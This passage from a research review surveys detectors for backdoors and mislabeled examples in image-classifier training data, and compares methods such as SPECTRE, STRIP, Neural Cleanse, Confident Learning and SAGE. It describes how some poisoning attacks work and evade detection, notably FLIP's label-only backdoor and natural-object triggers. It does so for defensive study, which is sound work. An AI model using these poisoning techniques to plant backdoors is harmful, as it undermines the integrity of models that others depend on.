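SPECTRE handles classes whose natural variation hides the attack. It estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a minority of bad examples can't distort much, and rescales the representations so that this variation is about equal in every direction. Then it looks for examples that remain unusual. SPECTRE still assumes that planted examples are a minority and that their representations differ from those of clean examples.

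STRIP tests each input by blending it with many clean pictures and recording the model's predictions. For an ordinary photograph of a horse, the predictions change depending on which picture is blended in. If the input contains a trigger, the model tends to keep predicting the attacker's class, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions vary too little. This method assumes that the trigger overpowers everything else in the picture, and it requires clean images.

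*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that STRIP had an AUROC of 0.9996 against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10. STRIP's AUROC was 0.14, far worse than guessing, against an attack that planted 0.3% of the data and was designed to keep the representations of planted and clean examples mixed.

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model instead of the data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to that class. The search adjusts a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, that says where the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

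$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor in a class if a suspiciously small patch is enough to make the model assign images to that class. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *EX-RAY* that this test relies on attackers choosing small triggers to avoid notice.

### Why a trigger is just another feature

All five detectors make an assumption about the attack or about clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every detector has to. Like a cat's ears, a trigger is a feature that appears in some inputs and predicts a label. To tell which feature was planted, you need to know what the data would have looked like without the attack. In classical statistics one can assume that clean data follow, say, a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural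 photographs. The paper supports its argument with examples, not a proof that detection without assumptions is impossible.

In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" for other things wearing hats. A person inspecting the training set would have found only correctly labeled cats, some of them wearing hats, as cats in real photographs sometimes do.

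For another example, they changed nothing in the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures made a CIFAR-10 model more likely to answer "deer". An attacker can use the ball or the antlers just like a planted trigger, although the model learned both from honest data. (The answer "tennis ball" isn't even wrong, exactly. The picture does contain one.)

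Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses into four groups by the assumption each one relies on. The table lists these groups, and its last column adds accidental faults or harmless quirks that could also fit each assumption.

| Assumption | Defenses | What breaks it | What else could fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted and clean examples have separable representations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Attacks designed to keep them mixed | A rare breed, or one camera's pictures |
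| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | A large or natural trigger, such as a hat | A logo that always appears with one class |
| Planted examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Some clean-label attacks | Ordinary wrong labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Splitting the data and voting | Real data, where rare features matter | Any fault small enough for the certificate |

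The assumption about accuracy looks the most promising for catching accidental corruption because it concerns how an example affects the model. A wrong label usually harms the model whether or not it resembles other wrong labels. Separable representations and small triggers are signs that an example is unusual, but unusual examples can be harmless.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Suppose we train many models on random subsets of the data. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance on examples with a certain feature when the subset contains $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is

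$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the improvement from one more example. A picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. A backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the model ignores the trigger when there are no planted examples and obeys it when all of them are present. If some natural feature is even stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defense has no reason to prefer the planted one.

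To measure this, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affected the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and removed the 10% of the data that appeared most often in such groups (20% in one experiment).

The experiments covered eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct labels (clean-label attacks). After removal and retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83% in every case. Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely helped against the wrong-label attacks. Spectral signatures worked well against three of the clean-label attacks but left accuracy at 31% or less on three of the wrong-label ones. Inverse self-paced learning, which is based on the assumption that training on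 planted examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones, kept accuracy above 82% in seven of the eight cases. These results suggest that an example's effect on a model is a better sign of tampering than how unusual the example looks inside it.

The assumption failed at first in an experiment where 5% of the images were planted. A random half of the data still contained so many planted images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero and the AUROC of the strength estimate was 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The method would probably also miss an accidental shortcut that appears in thousands of pictures, such as grass behind nearly every cow, because one more example would make no difference there either.

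At the other extreme, the rare dog breed is a strong feature by definition, so an algorithm that removes the examples with the strongest feature could delete the only pictures from which the model can learn that breed. The algorithm outputs a list of examples with something in common, but its score can't be used to tell whether they share a planted patch, a photographer's logo or a husky. Someone who knows what the label should depend on has to look at the pictures.

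### Ordinary objects as triggers

The hats were computer graphics, but everyday datasets already contain many real objects that could work as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside many others. The objects they found included jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. To use jeans as a trigger, they took photographs of guitars, skateboards and other things in which jeans were also visible, and relabeled them all as one target class.

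Wenger and colleagues planted 20% of the training data in this way, usually with ten classes. On Open Images, the backdoored models assigned 68% of pictures with the trigger object to the target class. They classified 72% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues then tried four defenses on six such datasets.

| Defense | What the researchers counted | Result |
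|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models in which it flagged the right target class | 16% |
| Activation clustering | Planted examples found | 9.7% |
| STRIP | Planted examples found | 4.0% |
| Spectral signatures | Planted examples found | 65.0% |

Even the best of these results provided almost no defense. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack's accuracy fell by only 4% on average. In a dataset of 10,000 images, 2,000 would be planted and about 700 of those would remain after the removal, which is apparently enough for the attack to keep working.

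The detectors may have failed partly because there was so much poison. If the clean images were spread evenly over ten classes, the target class contained about five planted images for every two clean ones. Detectors that look for an unusual minority in a class would have been wrong to assume that the planted images were the minority, whatever the trigger was. The experiment therefore can't show how well the same detectors would work against a few hundred pictures of jeans.

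The experiment also only partly tests accidental corruption, because the researchers planted the wrong labels, even though the triggers were natural. The closest accidental equivalent might be annotators who repeatedly name the wrong object when a picture contains two. Their mistakes would produce the same kind of pattern, but they would be unlikely to affect a fifth of the data and all favor one class.

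### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can also develop a backdoor without an attack. Tao, Wang and colleagues (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for fixed changes that push many different inputs into a wrong class. They found 315 such changes, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the model assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews.

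Tao and colleagues trace these backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on models with different designs trained on the same data. Most still worked on more than 70% of the images. The researchers suspect that all the models had learned the same misleading low-level patterns. The data may therefore be responsible even if every label is correct and no image is faulty.

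Detectors built for planted backdoors mostly missed these natural ones. Neural Cleanse found 24 of them. On 17 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP let through at least 20% of inputs with a natural patch trigger. Activation clustering also failed. STRIP blends each input with other pictures and relies on the trigger overpowering them, but a natural trigger is made of the same features as ordinary objects, so blending dilutes it.

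The same natural features also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues describe a clean ImageNet model that classified 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, a kind of sparrow, when a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak was added. A scanner that searches for small triggers will report this as an attack, but any model that distinguishes two similar birds by their heads probably has the same weakness.

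Liu and colleagues tested a scanner called ABS on models from one round of TrojAI, a competition in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA had teams sort backdoored models from clean ones. The planted triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to look for large ones. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it reported backdoors in more than 400 of 552 clean models.

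Their remedy, EX-RAY, compares the features in a suspected trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the alarm if they largely match. Across several rounds, it removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS, while missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. To get around the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues raise, EX-RAY assumes that attackers use features foreign to the target class, so an attacker who uses a feature natural to that class, such as a beak, might get past it.

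False alarms persisted across the whole program. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged in each of the first 12 rounds. They add up to 126 of 1,730 models, or 7%, with rates from 1% to 14% by round. In one round, half of the misjudged models came from just one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Models trained on that dataset may have learned shortcuts, or the dataset may have been unlike those the detectors had handled before. Reese and colleagues say more work is needed to tell.

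A false alarm of this kind can be useful to a developer because it may point to a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Reese and colleagues suggest that some of the program's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. But a false alarm is much less useful as evidence that a supplier tampered with a model.

### False alarms in clean training data

Anyone cleaning a dataset needs to know how many good examples a detector flags. Tamang ran activation clustering on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. Three runs flagged nothing, while the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. The data was the same each time, so the false alarms depended on chance differences in training. Tamang suspects that some networks happened to separate near-duplicates or visual subtypes within a class. None of the five runs on a set of chest X-rays raised a false alarm.

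Pal and colleagues' detector multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when the image contains a trigger. Earlier versions of this test tended to wrongly flag dark objects, which keep their shape when the picture gets brighter. Against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the new detector found all 5,000 planted images but also flagged about 7,000 of the 45,000 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88% to 81%. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, the detector flagged under 1% of clean images, and accuracy didn't fall.

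Some researchers study backdoors as stand-ins for faults that arise by themselves, because those faults are hard to produce on demand. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to a trained model's weights and check whether its loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. If the two losses don't move together, the model is probably handling that input in an unusual way. The method detected several kinds of backdoor in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Preliminary evidence suggests that it also detects inputs unlike the training data and inputs altered to fool the model, but this doesn't show that it detects behavior learned from accidentally corrupted data.

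Few, if any, tests of representation-based detectors on ordinary label noise seem to exist. Tran, Tamang, Khaddaj, Wenger and their colleagues all used examples they planted themselves. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved still allows a rough prediction. Suppose 5% of the images labeled "bird" show something else. If they are all airplanes, the proof requires this group to be about 11 standard deviations from the real birds. If they come equally from nine other classes that lie in unrelated directions, each group makes up only 0.56% of the images labeled "bird", and the required distance rises to about 33 standard deviations.

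Human errors are usually more concentrated than that, which helps detection, but the classes people confuse tend to have similar representations already. A network that memorizes the wrong labels may also move the mislabeled pictures closer to their assigned class, leaving even less difference to detect.

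## Label-error detectors, and what happens when the errors are planted

Most backdoor detectors look for examples that stand out within a class. Label-error detectors, which data-quality researchers built to find accidental errors, look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. A wrong label does that whether or not somebody planted it, so these tools should catch planted errors too. Whether they could catch clean-label poisoning is less clear.

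### Four ways to check a label

The check that needs the least compute ranks examples by loss. The user trains a model on all the data, then inspects or deletes the examples with the highest losses. Loss is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. It is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability, so a label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 and one with probability 0.02 has a loss of 3.9.

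Nearest-neighbor disagreement compares an example's label with the labels of the $k$ examples that have the most similar representations. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the recorded label of example $i$, which may be wrong, and $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbors. The score is the share of neighbors with a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \neq \tilde y_i].$$

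Suppose a photograph of a truck has the label "deer". Of its 20 nearest neighbors, 18 have the label "truck", one "car" and one "deer", so $d = 19/20 = 0.95$, and a cutoff of 0.5 flags the photograph. If somebody has also relabeled 11 of the neighboring trucks as deer, only eight neighbors disagree, $d$ falls to 0.4, and the photograph passes. Planted errors can keep one another from being flagged in this way, and so can systematic mistakes such as the wolves labeled as huskies, but scattered random errors rarely do.

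The class-average check compares an example with whole classes. Let $f_i$ be the example's representation and $\mu_c$ the average representation of everything labeled $c$, all scaled to length 1. The score is

$$p(i) = \max_c \left(f_i \cdot \mu_c\right) - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

The score is zero if the example is closest to the average of its own labeled class, and it grows as another class fits better. Wrong labels also distort the averages, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average, then recomputes the average.

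Confident Learning is the best-known method, and Northcutt and colleagues used it for their audit of ten popular datasets. It works in four steps:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. No example's prediction then comes from a model that has seen its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give that class on the examples labeled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
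3. Assign each example to a class whose threshold its predicted probability exceeds (the most probable one if there are several). If that class differs from the recorded label, count a suspected error for that pair of classes.
4. Turn the counts into an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and flag that many examples, starting with those whose recorded labels are least probable.

The thresholds allow for classes to which the models usually assign low probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". A picture labeled "dog" that gets 0.65 for "cat" counts as a suspected cat. One that gets 0.5 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" doesn't count as either, although "cat" is the more likely label.

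### How many honest mistakes they miss

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let each detector flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, then counted the wrong labels it missed. If 20% of labels are wrong, flagging at random would miss 80% of the wrong ones.

The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each of three methods missed. The averaged margin method averages a model's predictions over all of training, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other classes. In "random" noise, a mislabeled example can get any other class as its label, while in "paired" noise, all mislabeled examples from one class get the same wrong label.

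| Dataset and errors | Wrong labels | Loss | Confident Learning | Averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13% | 33% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, human majority vote | 9% | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human label | 40% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Clothing1M, web images | 38% | 32% | 38% | 28% |
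| Food-101N, web images | 19% | 44% | 45% | 35% |

Confident Learning missed far more errors when all the mislabeled examples from a class had the same wrong label. The models that supplied its predictions had trained on many examples of the same mistake, so they had started to learn it. A variant that sets a separate quota for each pair of classes missed fewer of these errors (24% and 38%) but did worse on most of the other datasets.

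Real errors were harder to find than random ones when the error rates were similar. Human errors are often concentrated in particular classes. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a document dataset and found wrong labels on 1.5% of the résumés but 31.3% of the letters. Some errors may also be impossible to find from the data alone. George and colleagues point out that where similar examples are scarce, a mislabeled example can look just like a rare but correct one.

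### A model that has learned the mistakes

Pickler and colleagues chose how long to train by watching accuracy on held-out data, which limits how many wrong labels a network memorizes. Li, Fan and colleagues (*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 2026) kept training until their networks had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. They used the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, and 39.4% of the labels in the sample they checked were wrong.

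After two passes through the data, the class-average check estimated that 39.2% of the labels were wrong, and a majority vote among ten neighbors estimated 45.0%. After 40 passes, when the network predicted 99% of the wrong labels, these estimates had fallen to 2.9% and 9.0%, and the AUROC of the loss had fallen from 0.980 to 0.757. A developer who ran these checks on the finished model would have concluded that the dataset was fairly clean.

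The loss shrinks because training makes the recorded labels more probable. Training also changes the representations. A network can only classify a picture of a cat as a dog if its last layers represent that picture somewhat like a dog, so the picture's neighbors are now dogs and its label no longer conflicts with theirs. In the networks trained to the end, the true class was the nearest class other than the recorded one for at most 8% of the wrong labels.

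Li and colleagues found that some evidence survives in the gradient, which lists how each weight would have to change to make the label more probable. For a label $y$ with probability $p_y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell(y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla \varphi_y,$$

where $\varphi_y$ is the model's score for $y$ minus a weighted average of its scores for the other classes. When training raises $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.999, the first factor shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. Checks based on the gradient's size, including self-influence, therefore fail for the same reason as the loss.

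Dividing the gradient by its total size removes that factor and leaves the pattern of which weights would change most. Li and colleagues compare this pattern with each class's average pattern, relabel the example as the closest other class, and flag it if the new label fits better. The AUROC on the memorized human errors was 0.965. The method found 72% of these errors, and 97% of its flags were correct.

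On CIFAR-100, the detector found 28% of human labeling errors between related classes, which are the easiest to confuse, but 54% of those between unrelated classes. Li and colleagues did not test it on planted label errors.

### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels. It suits an attacker who cannot alter the images, such as a paid annotator.

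The attacker first makes an ordinary backdoored copy of the dataset, with a trigger on some images, and records how a network's weights change as it trains on that copy. The attacker then searches for fractional labels for the clean images, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", that would make the weights change in much the same way. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose fractional labels most favor a wrong class over the right one, and changes only the labels of those images. A network trained on the relabeled dataset responds to the trigger even though none of its training images contained it.

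In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested label-error detectors against FLIP on CIFAR-10. The attack changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%. When the researchers added a faint wave pattern to test images of trucks, a network trained on the altered labels classified 99.7% of them as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

The overall error rate of three percent understates how common the errors are in the affected class. In the version that turns dogs into cats, 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs, over a quarter, had wrong labels, and nearly all of the new labels were "cat". This resembles the paired noise on which Confident Learning did badly.

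### The same check on different features

Dey and Islam kept the attack and the checks fixed and changed only the network that supplied the representations. On the dog-to-cat attack, neighbor disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546, close to guessing, with representations from the poisoned model. With representations from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, the AUROC was 0.967.

To rule out the possibility that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 produces poor representations, the researchers trained the same network on the correct labels, and the AUROC rose to 0.995. This is only a control, since a defender with correct labels would have nothing to check. The network was well suited to the task until it learned the wrong labels, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with human errors.

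The results look worse when measured by AUPRC, on which random guessing would score 0.03. Neighbor disagreement scored 0.05 on the poisoned model's representations and 0.35 on DINOv2's. The trimmed class-average check scored 0.04 and 0.73, respectively.

Loss also did poorly on the poisoned model, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog-to-cat attack. Li and colleagues coincidentally got the same figure for memorized human errors, with very different networks and error rates. Dey and Islam measured the loss after training had finished, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that measuring it earlier might have worked better.

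A neighbor check can't separate planted errors from accidental ones. On the truck-to-deer attack, with a cutoff of 0.5 and DINOv2's representations, it flagged 2,981 images, including 91.3% of those with planted labels. The attacker never touched about 1,600 of the flagged images. The study counts all of these as false alarms, but some may be CIFAR-10's own labeling mistakes, which a developer would also want to find. CIFAR-10 probably has at least 270 such mistakes.

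### Deleting the same number of images

To see which check gave the best protection, Dey and Islam used each one to delete the same number of images, then trained a new network on the rest. The number came from the neighbor check's cutoff, so a defender could have set it without knowing about the attack. It was 2,728 images for the dog-to-cat attack and 2,981 for truck-to-deer. All three checks in the table used DINOv2's representations.

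| Check | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | Attack success, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Neighbor disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.2% |

Without a defense, the dog-to-cat attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. The class-average check had the lowest AUROC of the three but gave by far the best protection. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the deletions came only from the top 5.5%. The class-average check had placed far more of the planted labels in that portion than the other two had.

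AUPRC predicted the outcome better, but not perfectly. Neighbor disagreement and Confident Learning had almost the same AUPRC on dog-to-cat but left clearly different attack success rates. The untrimmed class-average check had an AUPRC of 0.673, lower than the trimmed check's, yet it left a slightly lower attack success rate, 23.0%. That difference in attack success is too small to mean much, because the trimmed check's result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs.

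Even in the best result, the backdoor still worked, and the network classified 25.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats. A network trained on correct labels makes the same mistake on 6.1% of them through ordinary confusion, so about 20 points of the 25.7% are due to the attack.

### What the backdoor detectors delete

The attack still leaves a trace in the poisoned model's representations, which detectors that look for unusual groups can use. Jha and colleagues had recommended SPECTRE against FLIP. Dey and Islam confirmed that it works on truck-to-deer, where it cut attack success to about 1%, but it deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. The class-average check deleted 2,981 images, left 0.2% attack success and gave a more accurate model. On dog-to-cat, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and attack success was still 51.3%.

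The next table shows how many correctly labeled images each method would delete to catch 90% of the planted labels. The class-average check uses DINOv2, and the rest use the poisoned model. A defender couldn't choose these cutoffs in practice, because that requires knowing which labels are planted.

| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, trimmed | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Not reached |
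| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Not reached |
| Loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

"Not reached" means the method missed more than 10% of the planted labels even after deleting half of every class. SPECTRE did much better when given the attacker's target class. It then caught 82.8% of the planted dog-to-cat labels but also removed 1,739 good images, which is about as good as the class-average check.

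Switching to DINOv2 doesn't help the backdoor detectors. Within the target class on dog-to-cat, the AUROC of activation clustering fell from 0.903 on the poisoned model's representations to 0.122 on DINOv2's. Activation clustering looks for a group of examples that the poisoned network has learned to treat differently, and DINOv2 never learned the trigger. To use both kinds of detector, a developer therefore needs two sets of representations, one from a model trained on the suspect data and one from a model trained without its labels.

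Running DINOv2 over the dataset took only 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE requires an additional full training run, because it needs the poisoned model.

### Where the result may not hold

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one network design, one attack size and four pairs of classes. A second trigger, a small patch in one corner, succeeded only 32.4% of the time without any defense, so they drew no conclusions from it. They suspect the patch was too weak, because Jha and colleagues had put it in all four corners.

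The class-average check removed the attack completely on one pair, truck-to-deer, and left about 24% attack success on the other three. The researchers had counted in advance how many images in each pair's first class already had neighbors mostly from the second. They found 265 dogs among the cats, 82 cats among the dogs, 72 cars among the trucks and no trucks among the deer. Changing the label of a dog that already resembles the surrounding cats creates little conflict for a check to find. Accidental errors between similar classes are hard to detect for the same reason, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Only truck-to-deer had a count of zero, so the link between a zero count and complete removal of the attack rests on one pair.

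DINOv2 may also be unusually good at this dataset. It was trained without CIFAR-10's labels, but its training data included web images much like CIFAR-10's, and a simple neighbor vote on its representations classifies 96.3% of the test images correctly. That accuracy may not carry over to medical scans or factory photographs, and would need to be tested there.

An attacker who knows which check the defender will run can choose wrong labels that the check tends to miss. This hurt the class-average check more than the cruder neighbor check, and switching to the other check afterward gave no clear benefit. Avoiding detection also made the attack much weaker. Accidental errors aren't chosen to evade a check, so a developer who only wants to find mistakes can ignore this weakness.

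### Noisy-label methods against other attacks

Researchers had used mislabel finders against simpler attacks years earlier. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, adapted one that ranks examples by the probability of their recorded label. It deletes those below the steepest rise in probability, retrains the model and repeats. They tried it on seven small datasets with 10% of the training examples planted. One attack flipped labels at random, and the other started from a wrong label and then altered the example to do the most harm.

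Müller and colleagues report error rates at least 50% lower than those of earlier defenses. Both attacks were meant to reduce overall accuracy and used plainly wrong labels, so they resemble the accidental errors the tool was built for. The researchers also stopped training early to keep the network from fitting the planted examples.

Some training methods include this kind of filtering. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each learns only from the examples on which the other's loss is low. This should weaken a backdoor if the planted examples have high losses early in training, as mislabeled examples usually do. It may fail when the images contain a trigger, because a trigger can make the planted label easy to learn. Dey and Islam tested only deletion against FLIP, and they suggest trying relabeling or a loss function that tolerates wrong labels.

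Confusion Training, by contrast, adds label noise. It mixes in clean images with random labels, which stop the network from learning the ordinary classes. The network can still learn the trigger, so the examples it continues to fit are suspect. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAGE* on four clean-label backdoors that each succeeded about 90% of the time without a defense. Attack success fell to 10% for one backdoor, but only to between 57% and 81% for the other three.

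They also tested a neighbor check, Deep k-NN, on poisoned images whose labels were correct. Each of the three attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Two of them slightly altered images from another class to move their representations toward that picture's. An altered image's neighbors may then have a different label, even though its own is correct. The check found 4% to 44% of the planted images, and attack success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, fell to at most 20%.

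The results for the third attack, gradient matching, warrant some caution. Undefended models were about 95% accurate, while models trained after any of the five defenses were 88% to 91% accurate. Deep k-NN had removed only about 0.5% of the images, too few to plausibly explain the drop. Some other difference in training may have reduced both the accuracy and the attack's success.

### Learning from a few confirmed examples

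Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10, these are two poisoned images and 20 clean ones (two per class). These are too few to train an ordinary classifier, so SAGE first trains a network on CIFAR-100 to give images of the same class similar representations. It then scores each remaining training image by its similarity to the checked ones.

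Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and checked image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With $\tau = 13$ and a similarity of 0.3 to each of the 20 clean images, the two poisons outweigh them once the similarity to each poison reaches about 0.48.

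SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average against the three attacks on a single chosen picture. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in all, and attack success was at most 5%. The caution about gradient matching applies to these results too. SAGE reduced the success of the four backdoors from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. The clean examples had to cover every class. When they were picked at random from the whole dataset, SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 good images, up from around 200.

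Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE on accidental errors, on attackers who know about it, or with a poisoned image mistakenly confirmed as clean. Its formula uses only the image, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether its label is "cat" or "dog". As it stands, SAGE can't detect honest labeling mistakes or the labels that FLIP changes. If someone first confirmed a couple of examples, it might find accidental faults that are visible in the images, such as a banner that a scraper captured with the photographs.

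## Influence functions and the errors they expose

Most detectors judge an example by its label, its representation or its likeness to other examples. Data attribution instead estimates which training examples caused a particular model behavior. The direct way to measure one example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much one observation can change an estimate, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

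### Giving one example slightly more weight

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives the formula in a few steps. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model's weights are $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, which lists how steeply the average loss changes with each weight, is zero.

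1. Count example $z$ slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Training now minimizes $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ and ends at slightly different weights $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$.
2. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
3. The new weights are close to the old ones, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) \approx H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move.
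4. Solving for the movement gives $\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. To see what this does to the loss on another example $z'$, multiply the movement by the gradient of that loss, then divide by $\varepsilon$.

The result is the influence of $z$ on $z'$:

$$I(z,z') = -\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, measures how the loss on $z$ changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this gradient into a shift in the weights, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The remaining gradient converts that shift into a change in the loss on $z'$. Giving $z$ more weight raises the loss on $z'$ if $I$ is positive and lowers it if $I$ is negative. Deleting $z$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon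 = -1/n$, so it changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-I/n$.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither holds for a large neural network, and the true Hessian may not have a usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace it with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant to the diagonal so that it can be inverted. The matrix is also too big to store, since a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. The LiSSA algorithm approximates the product of the inverse and a gradient through hundreds or thousands of small corrections. EK-FAC, another algorithm, treats each layer separately and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

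To test how accurate the scores remain, researchers train many models on random parts of the data, add up the scores of the examples in each part, and check whether the sums rank the models' results correctly. The rank correlation is 1 if the order is perfect and 0 if the scores are useless. Zhu and Cangelosi measured 0.50 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.43 on photographs of food. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, measured only 0.10 on MNIST with a different network and 5,000 training images. Influence scores are therefore rough predictions of what retraining would do, but to find bad data they only have to rank the bad examples above the good ones.

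### Self-influence, trusted sets and TracIn

Self-influence is the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example. More weight on an example lowers its own loss, so $I(z,z)$ is negative, and researchers rank examples by its size:

$$s(z) = \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Thousands of other cat images support the label of a correctly labeled cat image, so the model would classify it correctly even without training on it. A cat image labeled "truck" has little such support, so the model learns that label mostly from the image itself, which gives the image a high score. The calculation requires the training data and a model whose gradients the user can compute, but no trusted set or any idea of what went wrong.

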